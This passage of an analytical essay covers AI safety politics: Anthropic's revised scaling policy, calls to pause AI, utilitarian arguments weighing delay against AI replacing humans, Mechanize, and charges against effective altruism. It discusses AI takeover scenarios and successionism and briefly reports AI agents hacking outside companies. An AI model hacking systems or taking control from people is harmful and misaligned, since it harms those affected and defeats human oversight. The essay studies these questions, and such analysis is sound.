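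Later versions sound a little firmer. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. The 2023 text had contained a rule rather than a statement of intent.

### How the company and its critics read the change

Anthropic gives three reasons for the revision. The first is that its tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that they are safe, but passing such tests is weak evidence that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that better models exist by the time they finish. The second reason is that the American government had lost interest in safety rules. The third is that one company may be unable to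 put some of the safeguards for the higher levels in place alone. The think tank RAND says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is unapologetic. He helped invent such policies, and says he wanted them to push companies into better precautions and give lawmakers something to copy, and that he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal. He also says the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause and badly damaged the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. Still, a senior insider is reporting that commercial pressure bears on safety findings, and removing the penalty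 removes only some of that pressure.

Critics read the revision as a broken promise. One said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also pointed out that the policy had always allowed changes if other developers did not follow similar rules, and that his own earlier writing had recommended such escape clauses.

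In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and he asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had previously called the policy empty.

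The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. Anthropic called the pause a commitment, advertised it to a government as a unilateral step and rejected the excuse that rivals were dangerous too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the outside analysts Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky is right that the company had reserved the right to revise it, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. He also had grounds for preferring to revise the rule openly rather than wait until it was about to take effect. But the company dropped the rule when it expected that keeping it might soon require a pause, possibly for years. That is poor evidence for the premise that a careful company will set demanding norms, though the weapons filters remain decent evidence that it can set less demanding ones.

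The policy may also have used up effort that could have gone elsewhere. One critic recalled that, in about 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments directly to slow it down and working with the companies on tests and conditional promises. The critic roughly estimated that 60% of the field's talent and money moved to the second plan. Someone who had backed that plan conceded that the critic's view of scaling policies had held up better than their own. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that if politicians had so little appetite for conditional limits, an immediate pause would have fared worse.

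### Asking for limits

Since the revision, people inside the companies have asked governments for limits more openly. In June 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

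On 28 July, employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

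The letter shows that concern about the pace of AI is common inside the companies, which supports the case for having worried people there. It is weaker evidence that staff can restrain an employer, because the signatories did not ask their companies to stop anything, and OpenAI welcomed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further in September, calling for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call. Their support fits poorly with Karnofsky's picture of rivals who would treat any slowdown as an opportunity, although supporting a shared slowdown is much easier than matching one that someone else has started. In the essay's second part, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess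 their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

People who favour working inside the companies see this kind of influence as the reason to do so. The head of a leading AI company was asking for rules that would slow his own business, and the heads of its main competitors had supported the general idea. The same proposal from a charity would probably have received much less attention.

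The complaint that Amodei was late is older than the essays. In February a reader of Karnofsky's post urged him to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, and accused him of having spent years making the idea sound unthinkable. By the time Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic had built Mythos and was using Claude to write most of its code. A limit in 2023 would have applied to much weaker models and left more time for research. Amodei's defenders can answer that hardly anyone in government would have listened then, but it is hard to know how much his own earlier scepticism contributed to that.

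Others thought the plan self-serving. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. Established companies can afford evaluators and paperwork that might be too expensive for a newcomer, and a company near the front has an interest in keeping its rivals from catching up. Reading the plan can't settle whether the charge is fair, because a delay imposed on everyone would protect the public from Anthropic while also shielding the company from its competitors. The charge would be easier to dismiss if Anthropic had first accepted such a delay alone, but Karnofsky had already explained in February why he thought it shouldn't.

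## The utilitarian argument for faster AI and its critics

Elmore wants to stop frontier AI development and Amodei wants to slow it down, but both think safety is worth waiting for. Total utilitarianism seems to favor faster development. This moral theory holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, regardless of who has it. If advanced technology would let trillions of happy people live around other stars, each year without it is a year without those people. Effective altruists who accept the theory would then have a reason to want AI as soon as possible.

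### What a delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, examined this argument more than twenty years ago and concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) agrees that each year of delay in settling the reachable universe prevents an extremely large number of good lives, but argues that whether people ever settle it matters far more than when. Many writers now use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

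Some simple arithmetic shows why he reached that conclusion. Suppose the usable future lasts T years and each year is worth the same. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by p gains p of it, because the future becomes that much more likely to happen. The loss and the gain balance when

d = pT

If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. A one-year delay would be worth it even if it cut the risk by only one in a billion. Even if the future would last only a million years, a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of 10,000 years. A total utilitarian therefore has almost no reason to hurry unless waiting leaves the risk unchanged or increases it.

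### If AIs took our place

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who wants AI development to speed up, accepts this reasoning for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle the universe. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that AIs that killed everyone would survive, and would probably build their own civilisation and spread. He thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he denies that it would destroy the 10²³ or more future lives in Bostrom's estimate, because AIs would live in that future instead of humans.

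Let r be the value of the AIs' future as a fraction of the one humans would have had. An AI takeover then loses only 1 − r of the value, and the balance becomes

d = p(1 − r)T

The table keeps the one-point cut in risk and the billion-year future.

| Value of the AI future (r) | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 (worthless, as after the asteroid) | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years |
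| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 years |
| 0.999999 | 10 years |
| 1 | None |

So even if AIs would do 99% as well as humans, a total utilitarian should accept a very long delay. A ten-year pause is worthwhile unless the values of the two futures are within one part in a million of each other. David Denkenberger made much the same point in reply to Barnett, saying that some people think an AI future would be better and most think it would be worse, but that the two are extremely unlikely to be equal.

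Nobody knows r, so a utilitarian has to use its expected value. r could be negative if the AIs suffer, or above 1 if they are happier or more numerous than humans would have been. Suppose it is either 0 or 2, with equal odds. The average is 1, so a total utilitarian shouldn't care whether humans or AIs control the future. A slight change of opinion about the AIs' inner lives then changes the conclusion. If the chance of 0 rises to 51%, the average falls to 0.98 and a delay of 200,000 years becomes worthwhile. If it drops to 49%, the average is 1.02 and preventing a takeover makes the future worse in expectation.

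Barnett thinks the evidence is about evenly balanced and that people should suspend judgement, which seems a poor reason to hurry. A total utilitarian loses almost nothing by waiting, a takeover may be impossible to undo, and a few decades of research might show whether r is above or below 1. Barnett objects that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. But people can be glad it happened and still think that caution would have been reasonable at the time.

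Much of the disagreement about r concerns consciousness. Bostrom has warned of a technologically advanced world with nobody there to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should be able to have experiences. Many effective altruists agree, which makes it harder for them to say that an AI civilisation would be worthless. Barnett suspects that they simply prefer their own species. That preference would be awkward for a movement that Singer, a famous critic of speciesism, did much to inspire. Some have told Barnett that they do value humans more and see nothing wrong with it, a view that is consistent but incompatible with impartial utilitarianism.

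Other readers questioned whether there would be an AI civilisation. Dylan Richardson suggested that AIs might have only brief moments of experience, or minds too strange to build anything like a society. Toby Tremlett pointed out that somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AIs could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail and the AIs would stop running too, so r would be 0, as with the asteroid, which lowers its average.

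Barnett's better reply to Denkenberger is that stopping a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans would lose control in a thousand years anyway, preventing a takeover today protects a thousand years of human control instead of a billion. With r at 0.5, the longest delay worth accepting falls from 5 million years to five. Denkenberger thinks humans probably will lose control eventually, but he isn't certain, and even a 1% chance of keeping it for good raises the figure to 50,000 years. He also says the stakes would remain astronomical even if the chance of losing control were 99.9999999%. That is true compared with the number of people alive today, because a billionth of 10²³ lives is still 100 trillion, but not compared with what delay would lose, because a billionth of a billion years is one year.

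Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over such periods. He argues that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years, and that hardly anyone would support a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits in a billion years. Another reader, Charlie Guthmann, answered that some distant outcomes are easier to guess than others. For example, someone who learned five million years ago that humans were coming might have predicted that chimpanzees would suffer as a result. Guthmann added that Barnett can't claim not to know AI's harms and then take its benefits for granted.

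### The people who would die waiting

Barnett bases his own case for acceleration on the better medicine and much greater wealth he expects AI to bring to people alive now. This case doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, and he has said he doesn't know whether faster AI is good or bad on that theory. He also thinks that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be powerful enough to cure ageing. One reader objected that this makes a good outcome sound as easy as a bad one, because curing ageing is a specific goal that somebody has to give the AI successfully, whereas killing everyone could be a side effect of almost any sufficiently ambitious goal.

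Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI development that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

This illustration counts only deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. The shares in the first column are invented.

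| Share of all deaths that AI would prevent | Extra deaths per year of delay | Delay justified by a 1-point cut in risk | Delay justified by a 10-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 31 million | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 13 years | 129 years |

Barnett is right about both of his examples if AI would prevent most deaths. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, the ten-year delay would allow 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented but save 80 million lives, so the delay would be worthwhile. His figure of nearly a billion also looks high, since about 620 million people die in ten years at today's rate.

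Guthmann argued for expecting less from AI medicine because drugs take at least seven years to win approval and many people already ignore good advice about smoking, drinking and loneliness. The approval time matters less than it seems, because even if every cure arrives ten years after the AI that finds it, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cure by a year. People's failure to follow advice is a stronger objection because it lowers the share of deaths that AI could prevent.

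Another reader, Guy Raveh, proposed speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett doubts that this would achieve much. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because making them depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that research alone would not have created. He thinks only AIs that can do most human jobs could build everything new medicine needs, and that the same abilities make those AIs dangerous.

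The table is also based on the assumption that a delay makes AI safer. Barnett doubts this, despite the practical arguments for a slowdown. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that AI will become safer the way aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia did, as people use it and fix what goes wrong. A Forum user called titotal liked this argument but didn't see how it supported acceleration, since people find it harder to adapt to a technology that is changing very quickly.

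Bostrom has now made the case for people alive today in much more detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

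(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. At a 96% risk of death, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but only because the 4% who survive would live for many centuries. Bostrom has told critics that he didn't mean such a risk was acceptable, and that the calculation leaves out a great deal, which is why he goes on to build more complicated models.

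In one of these models, Bostrom calculates how long to wait before launching AI if it becomes safer over time. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from launching AI is 20%, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points or more. Waits of more than a few years are rarely justified in this model, because fast safety research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research means that waiting achieves little. Bostrom finds that longer waits make sense if people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. His general advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it.

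The constant death rate biases this version of the model towards haste. Only about 0.8% of people actually die each year, because most of the world's population is fairly young. At that rate, waiting an extra year would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk by just over half a percentage point.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this sort of argument "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead. Häggström is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom are both considering people already alive, so they must disagree about the size of the risk or how much a delay would reduce it. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and has not withdrawn his 2003 argument. He also accepts that people alive today want things his models leave out, such as happy lives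 for their children.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Barnett acted on his views by founding Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. The company aims to automate the whole economy. It builds simulated workplaces where AIs can practise jobs, along with tests and training data. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large", since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. It planned to start with office work. According to Website Planet, Besiroglu named Google's Jeff Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among its investors.

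The news was more upsetting because all three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. *Announcing Epoch*, the group's launch post, says that it works to support AI strategy in close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities. Elmore told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute respected the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most human labour would be "a huge loss for most humans". Others worried that Epoch's research had been helping AI companies all along.

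On the Forum, one user feared another Anthropic, which people with ties to effective altruism had started and which ended up making AI more powerful. An Anthropic employee replied that Anthropic had at least set out to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize mostly didn't claim to be altruistic. Several people thought Mechanize's founders had betrayed nobody, because they had been open about their doubts for years. The record supports this for Barnett, who in April 2024 described himself in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* as more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He still considers himself an effective altruist, and says that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value in much of the movement.

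Jaime Sevilla stayed on as Epoch's director but said that he too supported faster AI, partly because he wanted his older relatives to live to benefit from it. He wouldn't wait a hundred years even to cut the risk of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%. Some Forum users thought that somebody in his position should not favour his own family. Others replied that nearly everyone does, and that he was really choosing people alive now over people in the future. The second point seems fair, since nearly everyone alive today would die during a hundred-year wait.

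The founders of Mechanize clearly meant to accelerate AI, but one Forum user saw no reason to expect them to achieve more than the many other startups with equally grand aims.

### Would utilitarians accept being replaced?

Barnett thinks that human extinction would be terrible, even if AIs flourished afterwards. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, fears that some people in the industry would accept it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, he argued that many people developing AI are total utilitarians or close to it, and that they might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

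Successionism is the view that AIs should replace humans, or that it would be acceptable if they did. Some successionists have no interest in wellbeing. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page calls superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has said that "we should not resist succession". Hendrycks groups Page and Sutton with effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and whose name parodies effective altruism. He worries more about utilitarians, who he thinks are more influential and sound kinder.

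Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism with an imaginary creature, the utility monster, which gets so much pleasure from everything it receives that utilitarians ought to give it all they have. Hendrycks thinks AIs could become real utility monsters. He cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman say that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated mainly by such beings. They consider giving the AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans the rest. Hendrycks likens the human share to a terrarium, though in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars it would include ten million. Bostrom and Shulman were looking for a way to keep humans alive, but Hendrycks suspects that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and the AIs would choose the AIs.

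Effective altruists often include AIs when they talk about the future. The Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate on existential risk defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, on the grounds that most of the future's value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. This supports Hendrycks's claim that many effective altruists would count AIs' happiness, but counting it doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing humans for it.

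Hendrycks's only numbers come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because AIs would be fitter to survive. The essay gives no sample or method for either figure, so they are best read as one well-connected person's impression. The figures cover AI professionals in general, but Hendrycks uses them to suggest that utilitarian thinking is common among the industry's leaders. It is also not known how many of the 10% are effective altruists.

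Hendrycks also quotes two people who have worked at Forethought, a think tank. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he expects to be better than humans at answering moral questions. Tom Davidson has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, but as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human dictator. Neither position amounts to welcoming extinction. In July 2026, Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote a guest post for 80,000 Hours about the other moral stakes of AI, in which he called AI with values at odds with human interests "certainly a serious risk" (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026).

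Hendrycks concedes that perhaps nobody he names would endorse human extinction, but he fears they would risk it. If voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian might think this would permanently rule out a far happier future, and release AIs able to take over. This is the strongest part of his essay, because it describes a case in which a total utilitarian does have a reason to act quickly. They lose little by waiting only as long as the better future remains possible. But the utilitarian would also have to be sure that the AIs would be happy, and be willing to override an election, which would go against the Centre for Effective Altruism's stand on people's rights.

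Hendrycks's essay got a mixed reception on the Forum. The user who started the discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* disagreed with its conclusions but thought it well informed. One reader replied that successionism is a bad reason to build superintelligence, because an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever odd goals it had, and these need not make anyone happy, including the AI. The reader added that someone who wanted a universe of blissful machines would still have to learn how to control what AIs want. Another reader was less sure and thought an AI might look after its own wellbeing very well while wiping out humans.

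Others said that utilitarians can still want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs might feel nothing or be miserable. Many effective altruists also aren't total utilitarians. In an earlier Forum debate about Barnett's arguments, one participant thought this was enough to explain why so few of them had become accelerationists.

Hendrycks wants the American government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research itself. Instead of utilitarianism, he recommends eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A critic in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* noted that people often feel closest to others of their own sex, race or country, and asked whether that made prejudice right. The same critic said that the paper setting out eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral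 weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

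## The charge that effective altruism is a campaign to halt AI

Hendrycks fears that utilitarians inside the AI companies will build superintelligence too eagerly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", by contrast, accuses effective altruists of trying to hold AI back. He says they belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of rich donors and the groups they fund, which frightens people into slowing AI development.

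The strongest version of this charge is that a handful of billionaires bought a policy, which could be true even if everyone involved was sincere and there was no secret plot. A few donors paid for much of the early work on AI risk. Some of their money paid the salaries of advisers in Congress and reporters in large newsrooms, which helped make human extinction a normal subject in Washington. The resulting laws could burden new companies more than established ones, or slow AI development in the United States while China continues.

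### The people who want more speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters think technology is how humanity escapes poverty and disease, and that frightened governments are a greater danger than AI. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed existential risk among the ideas that had demoralised society.

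Barnett also counts the people who would die during a delay in AI development, but he would accept a one-year delay if it made extinction much less likely. Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction, so he has nothing to weigh against those deaths.

When Trump launched his AI plan in July 2025, Fortune (2025) called the event a victory lap for the "accelerationists", whom Sacks now led in Washington. That November, Sacks appeared on the podcast of Andreessen's investment firm, a16z. In its notes to the episode, *David Sacks* (2025), the firm promised to expose a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were following.

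### Advisers on Capitol Hill

In the autumn of 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarises where they worked. Each of the three senators leading the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had one of these advisers. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in AI rules.

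The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for government staff in this way. Lazzaro calls the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowships on its website. It said there that government policy would shape AI and biotechnology, and that managing their long-term effects was one of its top priorities. Still, a voter reading a senator's bill could not easily have known who paid the people working on it.

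Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The Horizon Institute, which runs one such fellowship, replies in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. However, a funder may not need to screen applicants if they already share its worries.

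Stretton described the fellows as staff whom the AI industry had placed in Congress. Critics quoted by Politico likewise feared that talk of distant dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain the companies immediately. They were therefore accusing effective altruists of protecting the industry. Two years later, Sacks criticized much the same network because he thought it was stifling the industry.

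An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that effective altruism's influence was "an epic infiltration". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department who is outside the movement, disagreed when VentureBeat asked him about it in early 2024. He said the department had invested in AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Beall's company takes no philanthropic money, so he had no donors to please, but it does sell AI testing to governments.

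Some of the ties are close. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the think tank RAND, has long-standing links to effective altruism and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023. Meanwhile, RAND was studying how companies like Anthropic should protect their models from theft. But RAND also employs Marek Posard, a military sociologist who told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor effective accelerationism was "particularly helpful" when there are real problems to deal with today.

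The reporting shows that the movement's funders had access to lawmakers. It is harder to say whether they changed any laws, and neither Lazzaro nor VentureBeat names one that would have come out differently without the fellows. The other side also had far more money. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By late 2025 the AI industry had a $100 million political fund, whose first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that the attack helped Bores's campaign. Still, advisers work in the offices where bills are written, so a dozen of them may have influence out of proportion to their salaries.

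### How half a billion dollars became a billion

Sacks takes his evidence about funding from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In *2023*, a Techdirt essay about that year's alarm over AI, she used public grant records to estimate that effective altruist funders had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. Her estimate excludes grants for more immediate problems such as lost jobs, bias and disinformation. The total is plausible, since AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million.

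The larger figure of over $1 billion depends on including $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explains that two of her earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left this money out, and that adding it brings them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The increase mostly reflects the wealth of one donor, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, who gave the $665 million in cryptocurrency. His gift makes up more than half of the lower total.

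Weiss-Blatt also found that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding. The Center organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so this is good evidence that one funder helped to make extinction front-page news. But Hendrycks, who heads the Center, now wants the government to keep utilitarians out of positions of control at AI companies, so the funding did not secure lasting agreement.

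Some groups on Weiss-Blatt's map do want a moratorium, but the spending of Open Philanthropy, which she names as by far the largest funder, also looks odd for a campaign to halt AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy took a fairly technical approach, which included funding alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it turned down Elmore's pause campaign. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" and that the aim was to manage its risks while gaining its benefits.

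The psychologist Steven Pinker complained about waste instead. He calculated that the half a billion dollars in grants could have saved 100,000 people from malaria, at $5,000 each, and concluded that "This is not Effective Altruism". Someone who takes the risk from AI seriously would accept his malaria estimate but disagree about the value of the grants.

Sacks thinks the money explains why Americans distrust AI. He cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their press, their politics and much else, so no one can tell from the gap what effect one set of grants had. The donors also paid to spread different fears from the ones that Matthew Adelstein, the blogger whom Hendrycks criticised, described to Roytburg. Adelstein said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their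 jobs.

Newsrooms are a more promising place to look for influence. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the Center's donors. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the newsletter Dossier, concedes that there is no "smoke-filled room" but argues that whoever pays for a beat will eventually shape it. That is a reasonable worry about any paid-for journalism. Testing it would require comparing the fellows' stories with other reporters' stories on the same subject.

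### Malaria nets in public, AI in private

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt makes the more serious accusation that the movement's founders cared about AI from the start and used global poverty to attract donors and recruits. She draws on old posts from the movement's forums and on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing" effective altruism from a "core" one.

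Some of the posts are embarrassing. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that the group which became 80,000 Hours was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only insofar as it got more people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even people who, like him, supported AI charities agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, later said he had felt his career coach at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI.

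Some prominent people wanted malaria nets to be the public face of a movement whose main purpose, for them, was something else, but they said so on open forums. Others in the movement objected, and a 2019 guide advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. The poverty work was also genuine. Global health received much more money than AI for many years, and the nets reached the people they were meant for. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members often began with poverty and were then persuaded by the arguments about existential risk. That pattern is consistent with both manipulation and an honest change of mind.

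The posts are even weaker evidence of a hidden plan to halt AI. If there was an "actual plot" in 2013, it was to make superhuman AI safe. In December 2022, Grace complained that people worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down.

### Who would gain from the rules

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as the columnist Casey Newton recalls in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacks made a similar complaint about a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) notes that Amodei and Altman supported the idea.

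The worry is reasonable where the cost of obeying a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on them, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Weiss-Blatt says effective altruists have lobbied for strict licensing and limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Both could protect companies that sell access to closed models. She adds that they want developers to face civil and criminal liability, but that would also expose the largest developers, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to help them. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, which removes much of the advantage large ones would have.

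Scribner reports the administration's view that the safety ideas associated with effective altruism would leave America behind China. This is plausible for a halt that binds only American companies, but the global treaty Elmore wants would bind China as well. The charge is also hard to combine with that of regulatory capture, because a law that secured the leading companies' position would keep American AI going, and those companies would gain nothing from a law that stopped them. Licensing could partly fit both charges, by keeping newcomers out and slowing the leaders somewhat.

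By the spring of 2026, according to Platformer, a new frontier model was leading officials who had mocked AI safety to reconsider. The conflict later resumed.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his charge that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post had over 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this warning spread when so many like it had not.

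Amodei then published his call to slow AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk also wanted a slowdown. AI agents had recently hacked several outside companies.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media he grouped fears of AI with his impeachments.

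At about the same time, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of its chief technology officer, Under Secretary Emil Michael, and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Michael told Fox News that calls for AI safety grow out of a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian". Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth's remark is a better fit for the military's quarrel with Anthropic over permitted uses of the company's models than for an argument about extinction.

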